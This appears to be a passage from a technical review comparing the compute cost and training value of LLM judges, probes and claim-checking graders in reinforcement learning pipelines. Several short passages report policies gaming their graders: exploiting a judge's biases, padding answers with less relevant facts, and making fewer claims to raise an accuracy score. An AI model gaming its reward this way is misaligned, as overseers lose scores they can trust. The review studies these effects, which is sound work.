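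Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base several times with GRPO, changing only the grader between runs. Each step had eight science questions and four rollouts per question, with a limit of 1,536 tokens per rollout. They compared the resulting policies after 800 steps. By then each grader had scored 25,600 rollouts, or about 190,000 rollout-criterion pairs.

One grader was Qwen3-8B, which judged one criterion per call. It wrote only a 0 or a 1 and no reasoning, so nearly all of its work was reading. The other grader was a probe on Qwen3-1.7B. The model reads the question, the response and one criterion, but writes nothing. A small classifier then takes the list of numbers *h* that represents the model's internal state at the last token and calculates the probability that the response meets the criterion:

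probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* · *h* + *b*)))

Xie and colleagues trained only *a* and *b*, using GPT-4o's verdicts on 500 responses, and left the language model unchanged. The reward formula then uses the probabilities in place of the zeros and ones.

The probe agreed with GPT-4o far more often than the same model's written verdicts did. On macro-F1, which weights "yes" and "no" verdicts equally and is 1 for perfect agreement, the 1.7B model scored 0.443 with written verdicts and 0.835 with a probe. The 8B model scored 0.609 with written verdicts. The small model's internal state evidently contains information about the response that is missing from its written verdicts.

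| | 1.7B probe | 8B written verdicts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed judge time | 2.33 hours | 24.98 hours | 10.7 |
| Summed judge time to score 50 validation responses | 31.1 s | 492.0 s | 15.8 |
| Elapsed time of the run | 8.9 hours | 11.2 hours | 1.26 |
| Final policy's rubric score | 0.643 | 0.594 | |

The 8B judge has 4.7 times as many parameters as the probe's model, which accounts for much of the 10.7-fold difference in judge time. The remaining factor of 2.3 comes from generating and parsing verdicts, and perhaps from differences in software.

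### Why 22.6 fewer judge-hours saved 2.3 hours

The probe used 22.6 fewer hours of judge time, but the run finished only 2 hours and 20 minutes sooner. Summed judge time counts parallel calls separately, and the saving is what one would expect if about ten calls ran at once:

22.65 hours / 2.34 hours ≈ 9.7

The run also had to generate rollouts, compute the reference model's probabilities, update the weights and save checkpoints, and a faster grader doesn't shorten any of these steps.

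Comparing the two runs puts limits on grading's share of elapsed time. If everything except grading took equally long in both, the 8B judge took at least the 2.34 hours that the probe saved, or 21% of its run. The probe can't have taken longer than its summed time of 2.33 hours, so the 8B judge took at most 4.67 hours, or 42%. If both graders ran the same number of calls at once, the shares were about 23% for the 8B judge and 3% for the probe.

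These percentages can't be converted into GPU-hours because the published configuration omits the number and type of GPUs and whether the judge had its own. A rough calculation suggests that grading took a larger share of the compute than of the elapsed time. If a response has 1,000 tokens and the question, criterion and instructions add 300, the judge reads 9,750 tokens in 7.5 calls. Because the judge is twice the policy's size, this takes nearly 20 times as many operations as writing the response. Even if writing a token takes three times as much GPU time as reading one, the ratio of grading to rollout GPU time is 6.5 for the 8B judge and 1.4 for the probe.

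The measured shares are probably lower partly because each step had only 32 rollouts. Generating rollouts in small batches is inefficient, which lengthens the rollout phase. A larger run with the same judge could therefore spend a larger share of its time on grading.

### Did the probe train a better policy?

Xie and colleagues trained one policy with each grader and tested each policy on 100 questions. The policy trained with the probe scored 0.643 (95% confidence interval 0.573–0.708), and the one trained with the 8B judge scored 0.594 (0.523–0.662). This is weak evidence that the probe is the better grader, because the intervals overlap widely and don't account for variation between training runs.

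The test also favored the probe, which, unlike the 8B judge, was trained to predict verdicts from GPT-4o, the same model that scored the final policies. In a blind comparison, a human annotator preferred the probe-trained policy in 72 of 100 cases and the untrained model in 6. This supports the claim that the policy improved, but it doesn't compare the two graders.

Larger probes did worse:

| Grader | Policy's score |
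|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 0.232 |
| 0.6B probe | 0.562 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.643 |
| 4B probe | 0.588 |
| 8B probe | 0.506 |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.594 |

The 8B probe agreed with GPT-4o slightly more often than the 1.7B probe on a fixed set of responses, but it worked poorly as a training reward. In a sample of eight groups from late in training, the 8B probe scored all 32 rollouts above 0.95. Its average standard deviation within a group was 0.0005, compared with 0.032 for the 1.7B probe and 0.102 for the 8B judge's written verdicts. GRPO divides differences in reward by this standard deviation, so it probably turned meaningless differences into full-sized advantages.

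*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys several other studies in which the more accurate reward model also didn't train the better policy. In one of them, both the accuracy and the spread of the rewards mattered.

Probes generate no text, which is also the main advantage of scalar reward models. In the comparisons that Liu and colleagues collected, generative reward models used between 5 and more than 1,000 times as much compute as scalar ones, depending mostly on how much text they generated. The 8B judge here generated almost none, so replacing a judge that reasons at length with a probe would save far more.

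### Claude Opus against open-weight judges

Plesner and colleagues trained policies of 1.7B, 4B and 8B parameters on medical questions from HealthBench, and an 8B policy on legal and financial questions from PRBench. They screened 52 models as graders and chose 12 to grade during training. These graders used little reasoning and scored up to three criteria per call. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are more expensive than the training graders, scored the finished policies using moderate reasoning and one criterion per call.

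To compare costs, they graded a fixed set of HealthBench responses, with an average of 11.6 criteria per task:

| Grader | Criteria per call | Calls per task | Tokens per task | Dollars per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 11.6 | 21,321 | 133.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 11.6 | 17,093 | 99.70 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Up to 3 | 4.3 | 5,498 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Up to 3 | 4.3 | 5,514 | 0.45 |
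| GPT oss 20B | Up to 3 | 4.3 | 6,157 | 0.08 |

Opus cost 296 times as much as Gemma 4 26B but processed 3.9 times as many tokens. The rest of the cost gap came from a 77-fold difference in average price per token. Most of the extra tokens came from the way Opus graded. With three criteria per call and little reasoning, it would have used only 1.44 times as many tokens as Gemma.

Input made up almost all of the tokens for both models. Opus read 19,991 tokens per task and wrote 1,330, including a short explanation for each verdict. Gemma read 5,423 and wrote 91.

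### The grading share of a training run

Plesner and colleagues also ran Gemma 4 26B on their own hardware, where it took about 0.51 H100-seconds to grade a rollout. A run of 100 steps, with 120 prompts per step and 8 rollouts per prompt, needs

100 × 120 × 8 × 0.51 seconds ≈ 13.6 H100-hours

of grading for its 96,000 rollouts.

Calculating the grading share also requires the GPU-hours for the rest of the run, and the published figures are ambiguous. An appendix lists approximate "GPU-hours" of 12, 18 and 24 for the three policy sizes, on four, four and six GPUs respectively, but these seem more likely to be elapsed hours. If they were GPU-hours, the 46 completed training runs in the results would have taken only about 180 hours of machine time, whereas Plesner and colleagues report a total of 1,415 hours, with one eight-GPU machine per run. If they are elapsed hours, the completed runs would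 account for up to about 920 hours, and incomplete and repeated runs could plausibly make up the rest.

| Policy | GPUs | Listed hours | Grading share if these are GPU-hours | Grading share if these are elapsed hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 4 | 12 | 53% | 22% |
| 4B | 4 | 18 | 43% | 16% |
| 8B | 6 | 24 | 36% | 9% |

These shares combine GPU time measured for the judge with GPU-hours allocated to the policy, so the judge's share of the GPU-hours actually used is probably higher. The grading work is the same in every row, but its share falls as the policy grows because rollouts and training take more compute.

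Grading one criterion per call would require 2.7 times as many calls. If GPU time rose proportionally, grading would take about 37 H100-hours, and its share for the 8B policy would rise from 9% to 20%, or from 36% to 60% on the other reading.

The 0.51 seconds could be too high or too low for other runs. Gemma 4 26B has about 4 billion active parameters, so grading a rollout at this rate uses less than a tenth of an H100's peak arithmetic, and a better-tuned server might grade faster. But the measurement used a fixed set of responses, and responses can get longer during training. On the legal and financial tasks, the average response grew from about 2,000 tokens to 4,900, close to the limit of 5,000. Without prefix caching, an extra 2,000 tokens per response would add 8,600 input tokens over 4.3 calls, and grading would take about 2.6 times as much compute.

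Grading's share of the dollar cost depends almost entirely on which judge the operator uses. Grading 96,000 rollouts would cost about $43 with Gemma and $12,800 with Opus. If the listed hours are elapsed time, the 8B policy's GPUs would cost $324 at $2.25 per GPU-hour, the rate in the invented pipeline above. Grading would then make up 12% of the bill with Gemma and 98% with Opus.

### How well cheap graders trained policies

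The cheap graders often did as well as the most expensive ones Plesner and colleagues used for training. The following scores are for difficult HealthBench questions. The costs are for grading the responses used in the initial screening, and accuracy means agreement with the three expensive judges.

| Grader used in training | Screening cost | Accuracy | 8B policy's score | 1.7B policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
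| None (untrained policy) | | | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Grok 4.20 | $0.187 | 78% | 0.32 | |
| Gemini 3 flash preview | $0.091 | 81% | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 8B | $0.032 | 77% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Gemma 4 31B | $0.031 | 85% | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 4 26B | $0.018 | 79% | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| GPT oss 20B | $0.005 | 81% | 0.28 | 0.21 |

Across all three subjects, the 8B policies trained with Gemma 4 26B scored an average of one point out of 100 below the best policy in each comparison and achieved 95% of the available improvement. Policies trained with the cheapest grader that was at least 80% accurate averaged 2.7 points below the best and achieved 82% of the improvement, but only 46% on the mixed set of easy and difficult HealthBench questions.

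Gemma's result is somewhat inflated because Plesner and colleagues picked the model after seeing how well its policies scored. They also didn't repeat the runs under controlled conditions, so gaps of one to three points could be due to chance.

The comparison doesn't include any policy trained with the most expensive judges. Grok 4.20 was the most expensive grader used in training, and it cost about ten times as much as Gemma 4 26B in the screening. Opus cost about 80 times as much with the same settings. The experiment doesn't rule out that training with Opus might have produced a much better policy.

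Training with some weak graders made policies worse. LFM2 24B agreed with the expensive judges on only 52% of the criteria for the difficult questions. The 1.7B policy trained with it ended up writing responses of about one token, and the policy's score on those questions fell from 0.08 to 0.03. A grader's accuracy didn't always predict this harm. Qwen3 8B was nearly as accurate as Gemma 4 26B and cost more in the screening, yet it left policies of all three sizes worse than before training.

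Small policies were also less likely to benefit. On the mixed HealthBench questions, the 1.7B policy scored lower than the untrained model when trained with 7 of the 11 graders. It improved with only three: the two Gemma models and Gemini 3 flash preview.

LFM2 24B and Qwen3 8B also had the lowest scores among the 12 graders on GDPval, a test of professional work that Plesner and colleagues use to measure general ability. LFM2 24B did no better than Qwen3 8B, the model that the largest policy started from, while the other ten graders did better. Gemma 4 26B scored about twice as high. Its success is therefore mostly evidence about graders that use little compute but are more capable than the policy, and it may not extend to overseeing models stronger than the grader. The 1.7B probe did train a larger policy successfully, but with the help of GPT-4o's verdicts.

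This experiment measured success by scores from other language models. The three expensive judges all agreed on 81.5% of criteria, and two human experts found no errors in 50 of Opus's verdicts. But judges can share biases, and Plesner and colleagues didn't test whether the policies had learned to exploit them.

### Evidence for spending more on grading

Other experiments found that more grading compute did train better policies. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a GenRM to compare each rollout with a set of reference responses, and rewarded the rollout according to how many it beat. Making each comparison eight times and taking the majority verdict raised an 8B policy's score on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval2 from 39.4 to 41.3. Using more reference responses also helped, up to a point.

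These gains are modest for eight times as many calls, and they shrank as the number of votes increased. When the policy answered without reasoning first, eight votes lowered its AlpacaEval2 score from 35.2 to 34.8 but raised its scores on four other benchmarks.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found a larger difference between judges that reason before scoring and judges that don't. Policies trained with non-reasoning judges got higher and higher rewards from those judges, but their scores from a stronger reference judge eventually fell. Policies trained with reasoning judges could score very highly with the reference judge too. Plesner and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that policies can exploit a judge's biases, so a high score from the reference judge doesn't prove the responses were better.

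## Graders that check each step or each claim

A rubric grader judges the whole response once for each criterion. Other graders divide up the rollout and judge each search, action or factual claim separately. These are the existing graders most similar to a decomposed overseer, which splits an evaluation into many smaller questions, answers each with a separate model call and combines the answers. Splitting adds calls, but they can run in parallel or during the rollout, so it can increase delay much less than it increases compute.

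### A judge for every search

Wang, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained models to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Their method, CW-GRPO, uses a rule to check the final answer and an LLM judge to check each search round. The judge decides whether the search found new and relevant information, and whether the policy's reasoning was sound. In a successful rollout, only rounds that pass both tests earn credit. If two of four rounds pass, their advantages double and those of the other two drop to zero. In a failed rollout, every round gets the same advantage regardless of the judge's verdicts.

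The judge makes one call per search round, and a rollout has up to ten rounds. Each call includes the whole rollout so far, so later calls are longer, although prefix caching can avoid reprocessing most of the repeated text. Over 200 training steps, the policy generated 25,600 rollouts. The successful ones contained about 15,800 search rounds, of which 14% earned no credit.

The judge was gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI with 5.1 billion active parameters, running on a GPU of its own. Wang and colleagues put the added cost at 33%, which is the increase in elapsed time. The increase in GPU-hours is twice as large:

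| | Ordinary GRPO | With the judge | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 8.8 hours | 11.7 hours | 33% |
| GPUs | 4 | 5 | 25% |
| Allocated GPU-hours | 35.2 | 58.5 | 66% |

The judge's GPU accounts for 11.7 of the 23.3 extra GPU-hours, or about half. The other 11.6 come from keeping the other four GPUs allocated for 2.9 hours longer. The judge's GPU makes up 20% of all allocated GPU-hours, but judging accounts for 40% if it caused the whole delay. Some of the delay may have another cause, because the two methods train policies that search differently and may produce rollouts of different lengths.

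Judging each search as soon as it ends could hide the delay. If the delay were completely hidden, the run would take 8.8 hours on five GPUs, or 44 GPU-hours, 25% more than ordinary GRPO. But the judge would then have to check every rollout before its outcome was known, including failed rollouts, where its verdicts have no effect.

CW-GRPO raised an 8B policy's score on 400 difficult questions from 29.9 to 31.4, and a 1.7B policy's from 21.0 to 22.3. Ordinary GRPO ran for the same number of steps but used fewer GPU-hours, so the comparison doesn't show whether using the extra 23 GPU-hours for more rollouts would have helped as much.

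In mathematics, the step-scoring grader that Singh, Chen and colleagues tested generates new continuations instead of checking the existing solution. Its large share of training time is therefore only a rough guide to how much compute a model would need to verify a proof line by line.

### Judging while the rollout is still running

*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts grading before the rollout ends. Its policies operate a computer by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. The grader is a single 9B model with four roles. For each step, one call compares the screenshots before and after the action, and another identifies what the policy clicked on. Each call adds a few lines to a text timeline.

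After the rollout, a third role checks whether the timeline contains enough evidence for a verdict. If it doesn't, the third role picks a screenshot and sends it with a question to the fourth role, which receives nothing else. The loop runs for at most eight rounds. It produces seven scores for the whole rollout and a label for every step, which the system combines into one reward.

Training rollouts have up to 15 steps, so the grader makes up to 30 calls during a rollout. The final loop can add about 15 calls, or a few more if a round includes several questions.

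The calls for each step don't depend on later actions, so they can run while the computer carries out the next action and the policy's GPUs would otherwise be idle. The final loop has to wait for the complete timeline. Wan and colleagues trained an 8B policy with and without this overlap and measured the time per round of interaction:

| Seconds per round | All judging after the rollout | Judging overlaps the rollout |
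|---|---|---|
| Policy and environment | 40.2 | 40.9 |
| Overhead, mostly waiting for the judge | 18.3 | 7.9 |
| Total | 58.5 | 48.8 |

Overlap cut the overhead by 57% and the total by 17%. The overhead fell from 31% of the round to 16%.

The grader makes the same calls with or without overlap, so its share of used GPU-hours stays about the same. Allocated GPU-hours fall because the run finishes sooner. If every rollout lasted 15 rounds, rollouts and judging for the 75 training steps would take 18.3 hours without overlap and 15.3 hours with it. On the eight A100s that Wan and colleagues used, overlap would save about 24 GPU-hours.

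Policy and environment time rose in two of the three sets of tasks and fell in the third, so if the extra work during the rollout slowed the policy down, the effect was too small to separate from ordinary variation.

Overlap can't hide the delay from the final loop. In a test with larger models in the same roles, removing the loop lowered the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) from 74.9 to 72.6 for whole rollouts and from 45.7 to 38.7 for finding wrong steps. An operator who needs only one reward per rollout could drop the loop and remove most of the remaining delay with little loss of accuracy.

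SeekJudge saves compute in other ways, mainly by using a small model. Wan and colleagues compared the token costs of several judges on 43 rollouts. A GPT-5.5 agent cost about a hundred times as much as SeekJudge, and a judge built on another small open model also cost more. The calculation assigns no cost to input text that a call shares with an earlier one, which favors judges that make many calls about the same rollout.

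Splitting also keeps each call short. For a rollout with 52 screenshots, SeekJudge's largest call has about 12,000 tokens, compared with 48,000 and 80,000 for two other judges. This saves memory but may not save as much compute, because most screenshots go through the model three times, twice for the comparisons and once to identify the click.

Short calls can also make a judge more accurate. In one test, an 8B judge always received the screenshot that settled the question, but adding other screenshots from the same rollout lowered its F1 score from 68 to 61. Adding meaningless images of the same size did not, so the drop came from the competing content rather than the length.

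SeekJudge's most favorable result is its comparison with rule-based grading. Policies trained with SeekJudge succeeded on 3.3 percentage points more test tasks than policies trained with the benchmark's own rules, averaged over two policies and three sets of tasks. The difference is about 2.9 times its standard error. Rules need almost no GPU time, so here the added grading compute produced better policies on average, even though the same rules scored the test.

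### Four judge calls at once

A grader that has to wait for the finished rollout can still make its calls in parallel. In *CogEvol*, Tu, Zhang-Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to write interactive web pages for teaching. To grade each page, a scripted browser first opens it, operates its controls and takes screenshots. A 27B vision-language model then receives separate requests, up to four at once, for visual quality, content, and how the page looks on a tablet and on a phone.

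| Time in seconds | Pages from a 4B model | Pages from a 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Opening and testing a page | 7.5 | 13 |
| Judge calls for a page | 33–38 | 60–63 |
| Grading per step of 64 pages | 55 | 81 |

The calls for a page take only as long as the slowest one, but a training step has to wait for all 64 pages. The 55 seconds is an average over eight steps, and some steps must have taken longer, since 5% of requests took more than 71 seconds.

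Tu and colleagues measured about 120 seconds available per training step, so grading takes up 46% to 68% of that time. They describe grading as the largest part of the elapsed time. In production, a model the same size as their 27B policy takes a median of 59 seconds to write a page, so grading a page takes about as long as writing one, though the servers and workloads differ. The number of GPUs that ran the judge isn't published, so these times can't be converted into GPU-hours.

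The reward server also uses extra compute to save time. If a judge call has not returned after 32 seconds, the server sends a duplicate to another worker and keeps whichever answer arrives first. Judging a page from the 27B model takes about twice that long on average, so the server probably duplicates many of those calls. The policy can also write the next batch while the judge grades the current one, so up to 128 pages, or 512 judge calls, can be in progress at once.

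Even with this much parallelism, some forms of grading are too slow. An agent that explored each page as a student would, choosing controls by their labels and checking the results, would take from five minutes to tens of minutes per page, so Tu and colleagues kept the scripted browser.

### Checking every factual claim

Claim-by-claim grading makes many more calls. It uses a model to break a long answer into individual factual claims, searches for evidence on each one, and uses a model to judge whether the evidence supports it. Researchers designed two widely used versions, FActScore and VeriScore, to evaluate finished models, where a delay of several minutes matters little.

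Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used VeriScore as a reward during training. The original program took about two minutes per response, mostly because it made its calls one after another. Their version, which takes less than five seconds, extracts claims from all the sentences at once, sends all the searches without waiting for each to return, and verifies all the claims together.

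The speed-up relied on eight copies of Llama-3.3-70B, which extracted and verified the claims on 32 H100s. The 8B policy had 8 H100s for inference and 32 for training. Claim checking therefore had 44% of the allocated GPU-hours and four GPUs for every one that generated text, compared with a one-to-one ratio in PivotRL's baselines. The training software also runs a reference model and a second judge, which compares the response with the untrained model's answer. These may have shared the eight inference GPUs, in which case the ratio of grading to generation would be higher.

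The grader's size and the number of claims both contribute to this ratio. The grader has nearly nine times as many parameters as the policy. On the benchmarks, responses contained about 46 claims before training and 40 afterwards. At that rate, the run's roughly 16,000 rollouts would have needed 600,000 to 700,000 claim checks, each with its own search.

The main obstacle to using VeriScore in training was delay, not the total number of checks. Chen and colleagues also trained a policy offline on pairs of responses scored in advance, which required scoring ten responses per prompt, compared with four in the online run. Offline scoring can take two minutes per response without leaving training GPUs idle.

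The online run gave the better policy. Both runs raised the share of correct claims from 45% to 68%, but a GPT-4o judge preferred the online policy's answers to the untrained model's 54% of the time, compared with 38% for the offline policy. Without the second judge, the reward counted only correct claims, and the preference rate fell to 44% because the policy learned to include accurate but less relevant facts.

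### Less time with the same number of tokens

In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the time and tokens that claim checking takes and compared them with those of their own grader, KLCF, which uses less compute. The figures are averages over 50 responses. The last column is an estimate for a rollout of 4,096 tokens, the longest response their policy could generate. It assumes a grader the same size as the policy, the same three-to-one ratio of writing to reading time as before, and no prefix caching.

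| Grader | One call at a time | Calls in parallel | Searches | Tokens read | Tokens written | Grading-to-rollout ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 198 s | 10.6 s | 52 | 56,700 | 5,900 | 6.1 |
| VeriScore | 235 s | 10.9 s | 33 | 334,100 | 3,400 | 28 |
| KLCF | 57 s | 2.0 s | 0 | 1,450 | 850 | 0.33 |

Parallel calls made FActScore 19 times as fast and VeriScore 22 times as fast, which is close to the speed-up Chen and colleagues achieved. The number of tokens hardly changed, so this saved time but little or no compute.

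The amount of text in each call matters more here than the number of calls. VeriScore makes fewer searches than FActScore but reads about ten times as many tokens for each one. Some of that text is probably instructions and examples repeated in every call, and prefix caching could avoid reprocessing much of it. Caching wouldn't help with the search results, which differ from claim to claim.

The time to grade one response is also a poor predictor of the time to grade a training step. Grading a step's 512 rollouts with FActScore took 1,056 seconds, about 100 times as long as grading a single response in parallel. At 52 claims per response, a step requires more than 26,000 claim checks, so the calls have to queue for the available GPUs and the search service. If the 16 GPUs that train the policy were idle throughout grading, each step would waste 4.7 GPU-hours in addition to the compute for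 grading.

KLCF reduced the time per step to 127 seconds, which is 8.3 times as fast as FActScore, although the paper gives the factor as 5.4. Unlike running calls in parallel, KLCF also reduces compute, because it processes and generates far fewer tokens.

It does this by moving the searches out of the training loop. Before training, Li and colleagues have the base model answer each prompt eight times, extract the claims and check them against Wikipedia. The claims that pass become a checklist of about 11 facts per prompt. During training, one small model compares the response with the checklist, and another, trained on the checked claims, estimates whether each claim in the response is true. The grader still splits the response into claims but no longer has to find and read evidence for each one.

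The faster grading makes up for the 20 hours of preparation after about 78 training steps. Two passes over the 13,230 prompts for the 14B policy would take about 413 steps and save roughly 107 hours of grading. Later runs can reuse the checklists, so they would save the full amount without repeating the preparation.

KLCF, the grader that used less compute, also trained better policies in most comparisons, but the two rewards measure different things. FActScore rewards only accuracy, so a policy can raise its score by making fewer claims. KLCF also rewards covering the facts on the checklist. Most of the gap closed when Li and colleagues combined FActScore with a reward for the number of claims. On a measure that combines accuracy and coverage, the policy trained with that combination scored 0.610, 0.685 and 0.247 on three benchmarks, compared with 0.651, 0.692 and 0.242 for KLCF.

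## Why the grading share differs from pipeline to pipeline

In the pipelines where a model grades the rollouts, grading's share ranges from about 1% to 75%. The share depends mainly on whether the grader writes text, how large it is relative to the policy, and how many calls it makes. Rollout length, time spent in the environment and idle hardware also affect it.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning* helps separate these causes. It describes training a policy with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, using the same three judges as Ultra's RLVR stage. Of the 344 GPUs, 128 train the policy, 128 generate rollouts and 88 run the judges.

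The table compares this recipe with the earlier cases. Model sizes are given in active parameters, and a cell is empty where there is no figure. Averaging the rows would be meaningless because they use different measures. In *RollArt*, for example, the same four reward GPUs account for 12.5% of allocated GPU-hours but about 1% of used GPU-hours.

| Pipeline | Policy | Grader | Rollout length (tokens) | Measure | Grading share | Grading-to-rollout ratio |
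|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues | 7B | 7B scalar reward model | 1,024 | Allocated GPU-hours | 6% | 0.17 |
| Mei and colleagues | 70B | 7B scalar reward model | 1,024 | Allocated GPU-hours | 2% | 0.05 |
| Yan and colleagues | 7B | 7B scalar reward model | | Allocated GPU-hours | 12.5% | |
| *RollArt*, software engineering | 8B | 7B reward model | | Allocated GPU-hours | 12.5% | 0.14 |
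| Nemotron 3 Super, RLVR | 12B | Three judges, up to 22B | Up to 65,536 | Allocated GPU-hours | 4.6% | 0.07 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, RLHF | 12B | 22B GenRM | | Allocated GPU-hours | 11% | 0.25 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, student RLVR | 55B | Three judges, up to 55B | Up to 65,536 | Allocated GPU-hours | 7.8% | 0.12 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, RLHF teacher | 55B | 55B GenRM | Up to 49,152 | Allocated GPU-hours | 6% or 25% | 0.14 or 0.71 |
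| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 3B | Three judges, up to 55B | Up to 73,728 | Allocated GPU-hours | 26% | 0.69 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 7B | 3B GenRM | Up to 15,000 | Allocated GPU-hours | 37.5% | 1 |
| Zhao and colleagues, three other runs | 1.5B to 72B | 3B to 10B GenRMs | Up to 15,000 | Allocated GPU-hours | 25% | 1 |
| Wu and colleagues | 1.5B | 72B GenRM | | Allocated GPU-hours | 75% | |
| CW-GRPO | | 5.1B judge, one call per search | | Allocated GPU-hours | 20% | |
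| Chen and colleagues | 8B | 70B claim checker | | Allocated GPU-hours | 44% | 4 |
| *DecomposeRL* | 7B | 32B judge | | Allocated GPU-hours | 50% | |
| *RollArt*, software engineering | 8B | 7B reward model | | Used GPU-hours | About 1% | 0.02 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 32B | Rules, 32B judge for a fifth | 14,628 on average | Used GPU-hours, estimated | Up to 8% | Up to 0.10 |
| *DecomposeRL* | 7B | 32B judge | | Used GPU-hours | 60% or more | |
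| Plesner and colleagues | 8B | 4B rubric grader | | Used for grading, allocated for the rest | 9% or 36% | |
| *RollPacker* | | LLM judge | | Elapsed time | 7% | 0.10 |
| Xie and colleagues | 4B | 8B rubric grader | Up to 1,536 | Elapsed time | 21–42% | |
| *CogEvol* | 4B or 27B | 27B judge, several calls | | Elapsed time | 46–68% | |

### Graders that write text

The closest comparison between a grader that generates text and one that doesn't is between two pipelines with 7B policies. Mei and colleagues' scalar reward model accounted for 6% of allocated GPU-hours, while Zhao and colleagues' generative reward model (GenRM) accounted for 37.5%.

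The grading-to-rollout ratio was six times as high with the GenRM as with the scalar model. The GenRM has fewer active parameters, but its measured grading time is more like that of a dense 10B model, which would explain a factor of about 1.4. Its reasoning, which could run to 20,000 tokens, probably explains much of the rest. But the two runs also differ in GPU type, rollout length and deployment, and Zhao and colleagues gave grading as many GPUs as rollouts for every pair of models.

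Two of Ultra's teachers allow a closer comparison between grading with a judge and grading with a rule. Each has 128 nodes, 64 of them for training. For the reasoning teacher, NVIDIA reserves 10 of the other 64 for Gym, which runs the judge. The software-engineering teacher uses all 64 of its non-training nodes for rollouts because tests grade its code. However, its rollouts can be three times as long as the reasoning teacher's, and each step has a quarter as many.

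### The grader's size relative to the policy

Ultra's student RLVR stage and Lightning are the best pair for comparing the effect of relative size. Both use the same judge models and generate 8,192 rollouts per step. When Ultra's two large judges run outside Gym, NVIDIA's example reserves 64 GPUs for the GenRM and 16 for the Qwen judge. NVIDIA reserves the same numbers for Lightning.

The judges' GPU allocation is nearly the same in both pipelines, but Ultra has 688 GPUs for generation and Lightning has 128. The ratio of judge GPUs to generation GPUs therefore rises from 0.12 in Ultra to 0.69 in Lightning. A small policy can have a high grading share even if the grading work does not increase.

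The ratio rises about sixfold, much less than the 18-fold difference in the policies' active parameters. Small models take more GPU time than their size suggests, and Lightning allows longer rollouts. The two recipes use different training data, so the judges may have different amounts of work per step. NVIDIA may also have copied the judge settings from one recipe to the other without measuring how many GPUs the judges needed.

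Faster generation raises grading's share, just as a smaller policy does. NVIDIA used speculative decoding for Ultra, in which a small added module proposes several tokens and the main model checks them in one pass. With five proposed tokens, the average rollout phase ran 1.46 times as fast. The same speed-up would raise the ratio in the earlier example of a same-size judge from 0.37 to 0.54 if the judge ran no faster.

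### Calls per rollout and rollout length

A cost estimate in *RubricEM* (2026), which describes training with separate rubrics for each stage of a task, varies only the number of grading calls. For every question, one call writes the rubrics and eight more score the eight rollouts. Each scoring call returns the scores for all stages, so a batch of 256 rollouts, covering 32 questions, takes 288 calls.

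An earlier pipeline, DR Tulu, scores each rubric in a separate call and resends the long rollout every time. *RubricEM* estimates that scoring the rubrics together lowers the judge's API cost by 60–70%, so separate calls would cost 2.5 to 3.3 times as much. The estimate compares both methods on the same task, but it is calculated from token counts rather than a second training run. It also measures dollars rather than compute, and prefix caching could narrow the gap.

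The cleanest measurement of the effect of rollout length comes from Gholipour and colleagues, who compared two versions of one workload over the first 60 training steps. Rollouts took 49% of the average step in the basic version and 58% in the version with longer reasoning. The share taken by everything else, including grading, fell from 51% to 42%, but the measurement doesn't show how much of that decline came from grading.

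The effect of rollout length on the grading share depends on what the judge reads. In the example of the same-size judge, which reads the whole rollout, a 30,000-token rollout gives a ratio of 0.37. A 1,000-token rollout would give (1,000 + 3,000) / 3,000 = 1.33, because the judge would still write 1,000 tokens. Longer rollouts would bring the ratio close to one third but not below it. If the judge reads only a short final answer, the ratio keeps falling as the reasoning gets longer.

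### Environment time and idle GPUs

*RollArt* reports step times with and without environment failures for the same task on the same hardware. Failures lengthened the average step from 366 to 513 seconds. If generation and grading took as long as before, generation's share of elapsed time fell from 54% to 38%, and the share for the stage that combines environment actions with grading fell from 8.5% to 6%. Grading's share of used GPU-hours would stay the same. The main uncertainty is whether the failures also changed the rollouts.

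*RollArt* has the best comparison for idle capacity. In its math jobs, serverless grading raised the reward GPUs' utilisation from 6% to 88%, but the serverless version also had twice as many GPUs for rollouts, so the grader received work faster.

Zhao and colleagues doubt that sharing a grader in this way suits GenRMs. They argue, correctly, that a shared service needs GPUs outside the training job's own cluster. They also argue that a GenRM usually belongs to one job, especially when its rubrics change often, but NVIDIA's practice weakens this point. The GenRM that NVIDIA trained from Ultra also grades Lightning's rollouts, and an option in NVIDIA's Ultra recipe lets many training jobs use one copy of the service. This GenRM receives its criteria as text, so they can change from prompt to prompt without any change to its weights.

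### Judges outside the hardware count

Some pipelines appear to use almost no compute for grading because their judges run elsewhere. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding model from the software company JetBrains with 2.5 billion active parameters. Its training cluster has nodes for rollouts and nodes for weight updates. The graders, including an LLM judge for free-form answers, run on a separate cluster so that they don't compete for GPUs.

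Mellum 2 and Nemotron 3 Super both use NeMo RL and train on 4,096 rollouts per step, but NVIDIA schedules Super's judges on the same cluster as the policy, where Gym has 4.6% of the nodes. The same calculation for Mellum 2's training cluster would give zero. Mellum 2 also generates about 1.5 times as many rollouts as it needs and, after grading, discards groups whose rewards are all the same.

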